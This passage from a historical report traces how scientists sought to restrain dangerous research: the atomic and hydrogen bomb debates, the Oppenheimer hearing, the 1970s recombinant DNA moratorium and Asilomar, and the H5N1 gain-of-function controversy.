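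Szilard's colleagues persuaded him to send the petition through official channels. He gave it to Compton on July 19, and Compton passed it to Nichols. On July 25, the day the War Department issued the order to bomb, Nichols sent it to Groves. Nichols recommended forwarding it to Truman with suitable comments, partly to keep scientists with political ideas within "proper channels." Groves's office delivered it to Stimson's on August 1, five days before Hiroshima, and it went no further. Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, recorded three reasons for not forwarding it: the proper authorities had already settled the question, the scientists had been able to speak through the Scientific Panel, and Truman was abroad.

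*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* shows that Groves was meanwhile looking for evidence against Szilard and wrote about him to Winston Churchill's science adviser. Officials later listed the signers of Szilard's petition as "Important" or "Not Important" and noted when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, suspects that officials used these lists for retaliation, though the lists alone do not show that anyone lost a job for signing.

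Secrecy then hid the dissent from the public. When Szilard tried to publish the petition after the war, Groves's office had it classified again. An officer told him that readers might otherwise conclude that dissension had slowed the project. The petition stayed secret until 1958. The Franck Report came out in 1946, but censors had cut parts of it, mostly for political reasons according to *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012). Wellerstein deciphered one inked-out sentence, in which the committee feared that other nations would "regard us as a nascent Germany."

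The petition probably would not have changed Truman's mind. Ralph Bard, the undersecretary of the navy and a member of the Interim Committee, wanted to warn Japan first. He resigned, then met with Truman and argued that the naval blockade had made an invasion unnecessary. Truman assured him that he had considered the invasion question carefully. Truman later told an aide that he had thought about a demonstration and decided it would not be enough. Stimson argued that only a tremendous shock would bring surrender, and that it would save many more lives than it took. An official American survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would probably have surrendered before November 1945 without the bomb or an invasion, but historians still argue about this. Officials in the chain of command did keep the scientists' case from the president, but Gest himself thought that by 1945 the project had too much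 momentum for anyone to stop it.

### The hydrogen bomb

Four years later, the objectors were the government's own chief advisers. After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over from the army, asked its General Advisory Committee about a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb. This weapon, then called the Super, would use an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Adding more deuterium, which was cheap, would make the explosion larger.

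The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, considered a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, and all eight members present opposed it. They thought the bomb had a better than even chance of working within five years, but that nobody could be sure without building and exploding one. They expected it to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs and useful mainly for killing civilians. But in the same report they urged the Atomic Energy Commission to make more material for atomic bombs and to develop more of these bombs for the battlefield.

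Oppenheimer, James Conant and four others wanted America to commit unconditionally to never building the hydrogen bomb. They said it might become "a weapon of genocide," and that America could set an example by refusing to build it. If the Soviets built one anyway and used it, America could retaliate with its many atomic bombs. Fermi and Isidor Rabi used harsher language, calling the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light," but they linked American restraint to a pledge by other countries. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

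The ninth member, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. He had signed the Franck Report, but this time he had written to Oppenheimer that he could not bring himself to conclude that America should hold back.

Teller and Lawrence led the scientists on the other side. Herbert York, a physicist who later directed the weapons laboratory they had helped found, sets out their case in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. They thought the Soviets were bound to build the weapon eventually, so the United States would become a second-class power or worse if it held back. They also saw no moral difference between this weapon and any other. Neither argument is easy to dismiss, since the advisers who called the Super genocidal were recommending more bombs of the kind that had destroyed Hiroshima.

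The commissioners split three to two against going ahead, as their chairman, David Lilienthal, told Truman in *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949). Henry Smyth, one of the three, pointed out that a decision to wait would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Gordon Dean replied that a public renunciation might hand the Soviets a monopoly and frighten Western Europe. He and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly and build the bomb if talks failed. Truman sided with the advocates and announced on January 31, 1950, that the work would continue.

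York later assessed whether following the advisers' recommendation would have been dangerous. America exploded a ten-megaton device in November 1952, and the Soviets tested a comparable type of bomb three years later. In the worst case York thought plausible, the Soviets would still have tested their bomb on that date, and America would have started its crash program only after a smaller Soviet test in 1953. America would then have caught up within months, with a large stock of atomic bombs to deter an attack in the meantime. He concluded that the advice would almost surely not have led to disaster, though he gave it much less than an even chance of preventing hydrogen bombs altogether. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapon, was even more pessimistic about preventing them. He wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a weakness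 and carried on.

Early in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found an arrangement that let a small atomic explosion ignite a fusion explosion of almost any size. Oppenheimer then stopped resisting, and testified in 1954 that the 1949 program had been "a tortured thing," whereas the new design was so "technically sweet" that one could not argue against it. Hans Bethe, who had turned Teller down in 1949, worked on the new design, partly because he thought the Soviets could find the same idea. That was a new reason to proceed, but the bomb was no less of a threat to civilians. Oppenheimer's change of mind suggests that his moral objection had depended on technical doubts, or that the curiosity Rotblat had noticed at Los Alamos was still strong.

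### The Oppenheimer hearing

In December 1953 the commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. William Borden, a former congressional aide who had campaigned for the hydrogen bomb, had just told the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Strauss was now the commission's chairman, and Nichols, who had handled Szilard's petition, was its general manager.

Nichols's letter listed 24 charges. Nearly all concerned Oppenheimer's Communist friends, relatives and donations, and the false story he had told security officers in 1943 about an attempt to get information for the Soviets. The last charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, even after Truman decided to pursue it, and discouraged others from working on it. Oppenheimer admitted he had lied in 1943, which was a legitimate concern for a security board. But the commission, with Strauss as a member, had known about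 most of this when it confirmed his clearance in 1947.

At the hearing Teller said he believed Oppenheimer was loyal, but would rather see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more." Groves, who had cleared Oppenheimer during the war, said he would not clear him under the 1954 rules. Vannevar Bush, who had led American wartime military research, objected that no board should use a man's strong opinions to decide whether he could serve his country.

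The three-man board voted two to one against restoring Oppenheimer's security clearance, although all three members thought him loyal. The majority found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing and faulted his lack of enthusiasm for the weapon. On June 29, 1954, a day before his consulting contract expired, the commissioners upheld the result by four votes to one, with Smyth dissenting. The four cited Oppenheimer's character and associations, and denied that they were punishing him for his advice.

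Advisers did not lose their clearances solely for opposing the hydrogen bomb. Rabi, who had called the weapon evil, succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman of the advisory committee in 1952 and kept the post until 1956. Oppenheimer's advice had made him powerful enemies, who could use his past against him. Other advisers could still see that an unpopular recommendation might prompt opponents to use their old files against them.

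Hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos protested. Some physicists also punished Teller for his testimony by refusing to shake his hand. No one can count the objections that advisers then kept to themselves, but members of the science committee that President Eisenhower brought into the White House in 1957 still argued for a ban on nuclear tests.

Oppenheimer received the Atomic Energy Commission's Fermi Award in 1963 but never regained his clearance. In December 2022, 55 years after his death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision, finding that the commission had violated its own rules and treated him unfairly.

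### The movement outside

In the autumn of 1945, scientists from the bomb project's laboratories formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists. They lobbied against a bill that would have given military officers a large role in atomic energy, and supported a civilian alternative from Senator Brien McMahon. The physicist Edward Condon sat with McMahon as scientific adviser when Groves testified (Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy, 1945). Congress passed McMahon's bill in 1946. This was the movement's clearest success, although Truman also came to support civilian control. The law did not protect dissenters, however, and the commission it created later punished Oppenheimer.

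The scientists' larger aim, international control of the bomb, failed. The United States proposed a version of it in 1946, based partly on ideas from Oppenheimer and Rabi, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Hatz cites research concluding that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance.

Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report, helped found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December 1945. The magazine gave scientists a public place to argue about nuclear policy, and in 1946 it printed the censored report. In 1958 it published Alice Kimball Smith's detailed history of the Chicago protests. Its Doomsday Clock, which first appeared in 1947, made the danger of nuclear war familiar to millions of people, but it is hard to connect the clock to any government's decision.

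Rotblat switched to medical physics and spent much of the rest of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons. In 1957 he helped start the Pugwash Conferences, private meetings named after the Canadian village where scientists from both sides of the Cold War first gathered. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The meetings kept Soviet and American scientists talking when their governments barely spoke, but their effect on treaties is harder to establish. In 1962 participants proposed sealed automatic instruments to detect secret underground tests, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in his letters to President Kennedy. But the two governments could not agree on inspections, and the treaty they signed in 1963 left underground tests legal.

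## How did molecular biologists come to pause their own experiments?

Biologists who worried about recombinant DNA had freedoms that the bomb scientists lacked. The military did not read their mail, and in 1971 hardly anyone outside molecular biology knew enough about the work to interfere. The biologists could criticize one another's plans by telephone, at summer courses or over dinner. Robert Pollack, for example, called Paul Berg to criticize his plans for the tumor virus SV40.

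### The experiment Berg gave up

Researchers in Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to use SV40 in two ways. David Jackson, a postdoctoral researcher, wanted to attach bacterial genes to the virus's DNA and see whether they would work in mammalian cells. Janet Mertz planned roughly the reverse, putting SV40 DNA into *E. coli* by joining it to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they grow. The bacteria would then make many identical copies of the viral genes, which biologists call cloning. Yi (2025) explains in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Mertz wanted to return the copies to mammalian cells to learn what each gene did, including how it helped cause tumors.

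Pollack's call concerned Mertz's part of the plan. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reports that he reminded Berg that SV40 can make human cells in a dish look like tumor cells. (Donald Fredrickson directed the NIH from 1975 to 1981, so he was writing partly about his own record.)

Berg's colleagues had some reason to worry about accidents. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) points out that many early researchers had trained as biochemists and never learned how microbiologists avoid infecting themselves. Some still sucked up cultures by mouth through a cotton-plugged glass tube. When Berg later had his staff tested, all of them had antibodies to SV40, though none had fallen ill.

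After consulting other scientists, including the Stanford geneticist Joshua Lederberg, Berg postponed only the step of putting the hybrid DNA into *E. coli*. Jackson joined SV40 and plasmid DNA in a test tube, making the first recombinant DNA from two unrelated species. He left for another university in 1972, and nobody in Berg's laboratory put the hybrid DNA into the bacteria.

Mertz gave up more than Berg did. In 1972 she found that an enzyme called EcoRI cuts DNA leaving "sticky" ends, which made it easy to join pieces from different organisms. She used it to build SV40 hybrids that might have made her the first person to clone a gene, then sterilized them. The next year, Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used her method on bacterial plasmids and became the legal inventors of gene cloning. Yi thinks the pause in Berg's laboratory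 helped give them the chance.

Andrew Lewis, a young NIH virologist, had less luck in asking for caution. He had found self-replicating hybrids of SV40 and a respiratory virus, and he hesitated to share them. In August 1971 James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and director of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, walked up to him without introducing himself and listed ways to force him to hand them over. Lewis sent samples the next month. He also persuaded the NIH to make recipients promise in writing to take precautions, but a number of them broke that promise.

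### From a show of hands to a moratorium

In January 1973 Berg gathered about a hundred biologists at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, to discuss tumor viruses. They found no evidence that any known virus caused cancer in people. Francis Black of Yale argued that precautions would slow cancer research, and that five or ten deaths might be acceptable given the lives that research could save. Watson replied that he could not accept those deaths so easily, since the victims might have nothing to do with the research.

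That June, at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire, Boyer revealed that he and Cohen had joined two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics. "Now we can combine any DNA," someone called out. Two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of the NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to make time to discuss the hazards. Singer and Söll scheduled the discussion first on the last morning. By then, some of the biologists, whom Time numbered at about 140, had left. After about half an hour, a majority voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a study committee. They also agreed to make the request public.

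In an early draft of their letter, Singer and Soll (1973) warned of new viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature." They did not mention benefits in that draft, but they did in the version *Science* published in September. Publishing the letter made it hard for the Academy to drop the matter.

The Academy asked Berg to take charge, and he met with six colleagues at MIT in April 1974. Norton Zinder of Rockefeller University said that if they had any guts they would "tell people not to do these experiments." Cohen, whom Berg had declined to include, arrived a day late and learned that no plasmid specialist had been present. He threatened to write his own letter, so Berg invited him to sign the group's. Eleven scientists eventually signed, including Watson and Boyer.

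Their letter, published in July 1974, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that such strains did not already have;
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including tumor viruses, to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

The signers asked scientists only to "carefully weigh" plans to join animal DNA to plasmids or to the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. Berg's later count of three kinds of experiment apparently included this one. The deferral of other experiments would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The signers also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

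The letter had no legal force, but *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) concludes that everyone complied with it. The halt lasted only seven months and did not affect most of biology. The signers were asking others to give up experiments that the signers also wanted to do, and most researchers in the field depended on public grants. In France, the government's grant reviewers imposed a similar pause. Frédéric Joliot had faced none of these pressures in 1939, when he rejected Leo Szilard's plan for secrecy.

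The letter still annoyed people on both sides. Roy Curtiss, a geneticist at the University of Alabama, promised to stop his own experiments and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter limits. The British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson wished the authors had presented their statement "less pompously." A word missing from the version in *Nature* had made the letter seem to ban his long-running research.

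### Asilomar, February 1975

*Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the press. Most of the scientists were doing the disputed research or thinking about it. Reporters could attend if they published nothing until the meeting ended.

On the second day, a panel of plasmid specialists proposed elaborate restrictions. Lederberg worried that the restrictions would become law. Anderson asked which panel members had handled germs that cause epidemics, and they admitted they had little experience. Watson then called for ending the moratorium without adopting the panel's restrictions. Singer asked him what had changed in six months.

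The case for continuing the experiments was stronger than Watson made it sound. Anderson and a colleague had evidence that K-12, the weak strain of *E. coli* used in laboratories, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. The panel on animal DNA wanted to restrict many experiments to high-security laboratories, which hardly anyone had. Nobody could find out how hybrid organisms behaved without making some. Anderson later complained that people with almost no experience of dangerous germs had spent the meeting on hazards "not even known to exist."

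The virus panel wanted to go ahead under existing rules for tumor viruses, but Lewis refused to sign its statement and wrote a one-page minority report. He wanted researchers to wait for DNA carriers that were safe at least in theory. A day later, all the panel's members signed a new statement endorsing specially weakened organisms as well as secure laboratories. Lewis's dissent was unusually successful, given that he had no power to block anything.

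Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, had spent an afternoon promoting such organisms. His idea could let researchers resume work without relying on scarce buildings. On the third evening, lawyers described the lawsuits that might follow an accident, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up setting the rules. Fredrickson says that this made the scientists more determined to agree among themselves.

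The organizers wrote a statement overnight, and the participants argued over it until lunch. Berg then asked for a show of hands. Only four or five people voted against it, including Watson, Lederberg and Cohen. Cohen protested that he could not support a text without seeing its wording. The vote overstated how much the participants agreed, since Anderson voted in favor only because he had not had time to consider everything.

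### How the rules worked

The published version, the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), recommended stronger containment for experiments with greater estimated risk. Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory, while biological containment uses bacteria that cannot survive outside it and plasmids or viruses that can grow only in those bacteria.

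The two kinds of barrier work well together because a disaster requires both to fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that bacteria have a 1 in 100 chance of escaping in a given year and that escaped bacteria have a 1 in 1 million chance of surviving. If the failures are independent, the yearly chance of both is 1 in 100 million. This calculation is only as accurate as the survival estimate, and under the statement, researchers had to test weakened strains rigorously before relying on them.

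| Risk level | Typical experiments | Physical containment | Biological containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | None required |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally swap genes; most DNA from cold-blooded animals and simpler organisms | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes a mist | Existing carriers for some work; the safest available for animal DNA |
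| Moderate | Most animal virus DNA; DNA from mammals and birds | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure that draws air inward | Hosts and carriers that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Work that could create a severe danger to people or the environment | Airlocks, showers, treatment of air and waste | Rigorously tested hosts and carriers confined to the laboratory |
| Deferred | DNA from highly dangerous germs; toxin genes; cultures above 10 liters that could make harmful products | None good enough yet | None good enough yet |

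The authors ranked mammal DNA as riskier than frog DNA because it seemed more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. They admitted that such estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first." They wanted to start with the strictest rules and revise them as evidence came in.

The NIH's new advisory committee met right after the conference and adopted the conference statement as interim rules. The committee's first draft of guidelines drew many letters, most complaining that it was too lax. Its members then went through three competing versions line by line, and the NIH issued its guidelines in the summer of 1976. The physical containment levels became known as P1 to P4. The guidelines bound laboratories that received NIH money, but companies that paid for their own research could ignore them.

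### Scientists who wanted more restriction

Some of the best-informed critics did not attend the Asilomar meeting. Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, sent the participants an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the work alone. The group asked them to extend the moratorium until the public had a say. One signer, the Harvard geneticist Jonathan Beckwith, had led the first team to isolate a gene. The participants received copies but never formally discussed the letter. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* later argued that estimates of risk depend partly on how optimistic the experts are about technology and on what they stand to gain from it.

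Robert Sinsheimer, who headed biology at the California Institute of Technology, did attend. He came to think the NIH guidelines were inadequate because any harm would be "uniquely irreversible." The biochemist Erwin Chargaff, whose measurements had helped Watson and Francis Crick work out the structure of DNA, argued similarly in *Science* in 1976 that people can stop splitting atoms but cannot recall a new form of life. This argument does not depend on a disaster being likely, and better laboratories would address only part of it. It could also justify forbidding almost any new organism. In *Letter from Maxine Singer to Robert L. Sinsheimer*, Singer criticized him, as Berg did, for calling for broader restrictions while allowing what they considered recombinant DNA experiments in his own laboratory.

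The dispute became public in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a P3 laboratory for moderate-risk experiments. George Wald, a Nobel Prize-winning Harvard biologist, opposed it, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci held hearings at city hall. In July 1976 the city council called for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments and later extended the halt. The city also appointed the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, a panel of residents that included a nurse, an engineer and a businessman, none of whom did recombinant DNA research.

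The board heard scientists from both sides over several months. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended that the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some extra safeguards. The next month the council passed an ordinance that applied to universities and also to companies, which the NIH guidelines did not cover. The residents reached nearly the same conclusion as most of the scientists, but insisted that scientists should not make such decisions among themselves.

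Wald backed the Coalition for Responsible Genetics, a wider campaign that feared commercial interests would undermine the guidelines. Members of Congress proposed national laws. Some wanted strong penalties, while others trusted scientists or preferred to leave the matter to local governments. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* records that no law passed.

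### The breach at UCSF

The coalition soon had an example of what it feared. In January 1977, Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher at UCSF, began using a plasmid called pBR322 to clone the rat insulin gene. The NIH had approved the plasmid but not yet certified it for use, and Ullrich had mistaken approval for certification. According to Yi, the laboratory discovered the breach on February 4 but kept experimenting with the clones until March 3. The scientists eventually destroyed the clones. The public learned of the incident only after rumors reached a reporter.

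There is no sign that the plasmid endangered anyone. It is harder to excuse the weeks of work after the discovery, when several groups were racing to clone the insulin gene. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that among the young scientists it "seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules." Boyer's new company, Genentech, legally avoided the restrictions by building an artificial insulin gene from chemicals. The strict rules applied to natural DNA, which might carry something unknown and dangerous, so Genentech didn't need a P4 laboratory and avoided much of the hazard. In 1978 it announced that it had made insulin using bacteria.

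The NIH substantially loosened its guidelines at the end of that year. Specialists meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 had dismissed the fear that K-12 might become an epidemic germ, and experiments had begun to test the hazard directly. Biologists had also discovered that stretches of extra DNA interrupt most animal genes. Bacteria cannot remove these stretches, so bacteria are unlikely to make working proteins from natural animal genes. Grace found that by 2015 the guidelines placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research.

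### Was Asilomar a good model?

The Center for Genetics and Society's *Money and murder* calls Asilomar "a byword for how a scientific community came together." Scientists noticed a possible danger, paused their experiments, wrote rules and relaxed them as they learned more. Organizers have since applied this model to synthetic biology, climate engineering and human embryo editing, and reused the conference's name and meeting place for the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017.

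In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) set out the case against Asilomar, drawing on the scholars Benjamin Hurlbut and Sheila Jasanoff. Hurlbut argues that the public should decide together what a technology is for, rather than leaving the decision solely to people who stand to profit from it. On this view, the scientists at Asilomar chose which risks counted and left everyone else to react. Jasanoff and Hurlbut want new global institutions that would bring in a wider range of views before a technology is under way.

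The record supports much of this. David Baltimore, one of the organizers, opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of human genetic engineering and military uses. The organizers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who had taught Mertz, but did not invite him after he offered to talk about eugenics and who controls research. They apparently did invite Beckwith, who stayed away. The decision to leave out military uses looks worse in hindsight, because the Soviet Union, which sent five scientists, was by then secretly planning to use genetic engineering for weapons.

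The agenda also left out financial interests. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, four months after both men had signed the letter asking others to hold back. Berg knew about the application and, by one historian's account, feared that publicity would derail the safety talks. Cohen refused to discuss it when one of his co-authors asked about it at Asilomar. He said that he would not profit personally, and later said that Stanford would license the method only to companies that followed the NIH guidelines. The patent eventually earned about $250 million.

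The scientists clearly wanted to keep legislators out, and Berg himself counted avoiding stringent regulation among the meeting's successes. To do so, they needed rules strict enough to satisfy outsiders, and they accepted ones that hampered their own research for years.

Berg's main defense of the meeting was that it succeeded because it stuck to plausible risks that technical experts could address. In remarks quoted in Asimov's *The Biorisk Question*, he added that the public had seen scientists act promptly and openly, at some personal sacrifice, before an "entrenched, intransigent, and chronic opposition" could form. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, a leading critic, conceded that inviting more kinds of people would have risked losing control of the issues. Fredrickson adds that nobody should judge the meeting by what biologists learned later, either about the disasters that did not happen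 or about the benefits.

Berg's defense is more convincing for the laboratory rules than for the rest. Three and a half days were barely enough to sort experiments into risk levels, and a debate on eugenics would probably have taken all of that time. But the organizers could have arranged a second meeting for the questions they set aside. Cambridge's experience also weakens the argument that outsiders would have wrecked the process, since its residents learned the science and allowed the research. It also gives the critics little reason to think a more democratic process would have produced very different safety rules, though such a process might have made more difference to patents and the rules for companies.

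Berg thought that a meeting like Asilomar about later disputes would be "doomed to acrimony and policy stagnation" because those disputes involved too much money and too many clashing values. Participants at a 25th-anniversary meeting in 2000 agreed that the original format was no longer suitable.

About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 conference, this time including ethicists, lawyers, conservationists and security experts. They broadly agreed that nobody should use biology to make weapons or create mirror bacteria. They reached no consensus on artificial intelligence, synthetic cells, engineered bacteria on farms or research on dangerous pathogens. Richard Roberts, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist who had also attended the first conference, was disappointed that the meeting didn't have a very clear agenda.

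Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed experiments that make viruses more dangerous, is harsher in *Spineless. Again*. He thinks the participants chose easy targets. Hardly anyone defends biological weapons, and mirror bacteria may be a decade away, but enhanced bird flu viruses have existed in laboratory freezers since 2011. The wider guest list that critics had wanted may have made agreement harder, as Berg predicted, but virologists had already failed to agree among themselves about the enhanced flu viruses.

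## What happened when virologists could not agree?

In 2011 two teams of virologists altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. H5N1 rarely infects people and hardly ever passes from one person to another, but it has killed about half of those known to have caught it.

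The NIH had paid for both experiments, and its officials considered such work vital for pandemic preparation. If H5N1 could adapt to mammals, governments had a reason to stock vaccines, and health agencies could watch wild viruses for the same changes. But a laboratory worker might catch the altered virus and start a pandemic. Colleagues also worried that someone might misuse the teams' methods, which were about to be published in *Science* and *Nature*.

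### The advisory board reverses itself

The American government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether the journals should print the papers. The health department had created this panel of experts in 2004 to advise on research that someone might misuse. The board could recommend against publication but could not forbid it. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist on the board, says in The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* that its first decision was unanimous. The members wanted the journals to publish the finding that H5N1 could evolve to spread between mammals, but to leave out the exact mutations.

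Redaction made sense only if flu researchers and health officials with good reason to see the details could still get them, and nobody found a workable way to arrange that in time. Gregory Breit's committee had dealt with a few physicists in one country, but bird flu specialists worked all over the world under many different laws.

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would stop this kind of work for 60 days. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that they did not resume until January 2013, a month before the American government issued new rules. Like the biologists of 1974, they were halting their own experiments. But they presented the pause as time for governments to prepare and for researchers to explain the benefits of the work, and did not suggest that they might abandon it.

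In late March, officials called the board to Bethesda, Maryland, to read revised papers. A foreign government had judged one draft too dangerous to post or email, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*. By then Fouchier had made clear that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it. Francis Collins, the NIH's director, and Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded the research, argued for publication. The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, found the public health argument compelling, but he remembered thinking at the airport afterward, "what if something bad does happen?"

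Relman and the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm were in the minority. In a letter to the NIH that soon leaked, Osterholm complained that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce a vote for publication, and that the board had heard too much from people with a stake in the research. He had a point, since the agency that had paid for the experiments also ran the board, and its director had spoken for one side. That doesn't show the majority was wrong. The members had new facts about the virus, and the compromise they had preferred was no longer available.

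### Two statements in 2014

The journals printed the papers in May and June 2012, but scientists still disagreed about whether anyone should do more such experiments. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, doubted the benefits. Virologists had once put a drug-resistance mutation into a common flu strain and found that it crippled the virus. The strain kept evolving outside the laboratory until the same mutation gave it an advantage, and a resistant flu spread around the world. If a mutation's effect depends so much on the rest of the virus, a list of dangerous mutations from one laboratory strain may mislead people watching for the next pandemic.

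In 2014 Lipsitch and a co-author argued in *PLOS Medicine* that each study carried a small but real chance of infecting a worker and starting a pandemic, and that safer methods could supply the information scientists wanted. Kawaoka replied that his research had already shown that countries should keep stocks of bird flu vaccine, and he did not think the alternatives were good enough. Other virologists accused Lipsitch of misreading the data on laboratory infections, and the two sides argued about the numbers for years.

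Accidents at government laboratories that summer strengthened Lipsitch's case. In June dozens of employees at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to anthrax. On July 1 someone found six vials of smallpox virus in an unsecured storage room at the NIH, and soon afterward the public learned that the CDC had shipped a dangerous flu virus by mistake. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, but they showed that staff at respected laboratories made serious errors.

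In July about 20 people, mostly academics, met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and formed the Cambridge Working Group. Some wanted a moratorium, while others thought that would be too hostile to research. They settled on a two-paragraph statement asking researchers to curtail work that creates potential pandemic germs until someone had credibly assessed the risks and benefits. Hundreds of scientists signed it.

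During the meeting, reporters kept phoning one participant, the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall. He and the other longest-serving members of the NSABB had just received emails dismissing them from the board. Casadevall defended gain-of-function research in print that same year, so officials were not simply removing critics, though the timing looked suspicious. But they lost the people who had handled the bird flu papers just as they were about to need advice on the whole field.

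Vincent Racaniello, a Columbia University virologist, answered the Cambridge group with a website called Scientists for Science. Hundreds of people signed its statement, which expressed confidence in existing safety standards and called for open and constructive debate. The debate was not always constructive. On a podcast Racaniello co-hosted, his colleague Dickson Despommier wondered aloud whether the Cambridge group was "McCarthy-like" in its view of science.

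Racaniello mainly argued that nobody can tell scientists what to work on, because nobody knows where the next good result will come from. Casadevall, Imperiale and the philosopher Don Howard made a more careful version of this argument. They said that knowledge of nature is itself a benefit, though one that is nearly impossible to measure, and that counting it might justify taking larger risks than a list of practical uses would.

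Lipsitch, Nicholas Evans and Meira Levinson replied in 2015 that laboratory safety rules mainly protect workers, who know the risks of the job, but a pandemic would reach people who had never agreed to those risks. They argued for applying a principle from the Nuremberg Code, the rules for human experiments that followed the trials of Nazi doctors. It requires that an experiment be expected to produce results that benefit society and that no other method could provide. Defenders of the research disliked the implied comparison. They also had a practical reason to object, since a scientist who hopes for unexpected discoveries can't prove in advance that a safer experiment wouldn't produce them.

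### Too broad and too narrow

In October 2014 the Obama administration paused new federal funding for gain-of-function studies of influenza and of the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. Officials wanted time to assess the risks and write a permanent policy.

The pause delayed several flu projects that officials later judged low-risk. Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins University had to stop all his laboratory's work on seasonal flu, and suspects that grant reviewers misunderstood it. Universities also grew nervous. In 2017 biosafety officers at the University of Pittsburgh brought police to confiscate weakened bird flu viruses from Seema Lakdawala, and the FBI phoned her soon afterward. She hired a lawyer, and says the university finally acknowledged that the viruses weren't dangerous. The university says it followed all the proper procedures. Lakdawala now avoids work that might prompt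 the FBI to contact her again.

Yet the pause did not cover some of the research that critics feared most. EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit, was passing NIH money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China for coronavirus experiments, which continued. Reason (2025) calls them gain-of-function research. Ralph Baric, one of the project's lead researchers, has suggested that they did not qualify, because the virus had already adapted to human receptors, the molecules it uses to enter cells. Applying a rule about added functions requires a judgment about what the virus could do before the experiment, and experts can disagree about that in good faith.

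The pause ended in 2017 with a review system called Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO). A funding agency referred a proposal to an anonymous committee in the health department if it thought the project might create a potential pandemic germ by making a germ more transmissible or virulent. The agency then made the final decision. Few proposals went through this process. Two projects from before the pause resumed, and the committee approved a third with changes, although that project's money eventually went to alternative approaches.

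M. Anthony Mills, who wrote the New Atlantis essay, found no sign that the committee had rejected anything outright, but Undark describes one rejection. In February 2022 a team asked the NIH for money to study why certain mutations helped the Covid-19 virus spread. The researchers were using a weakened version of the original virus, which they said could not compete with the strains then circulating. They spent hundreds of hours on safety documents without a template. In July 2024 the committee turned them down, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful.

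### After Covid-19

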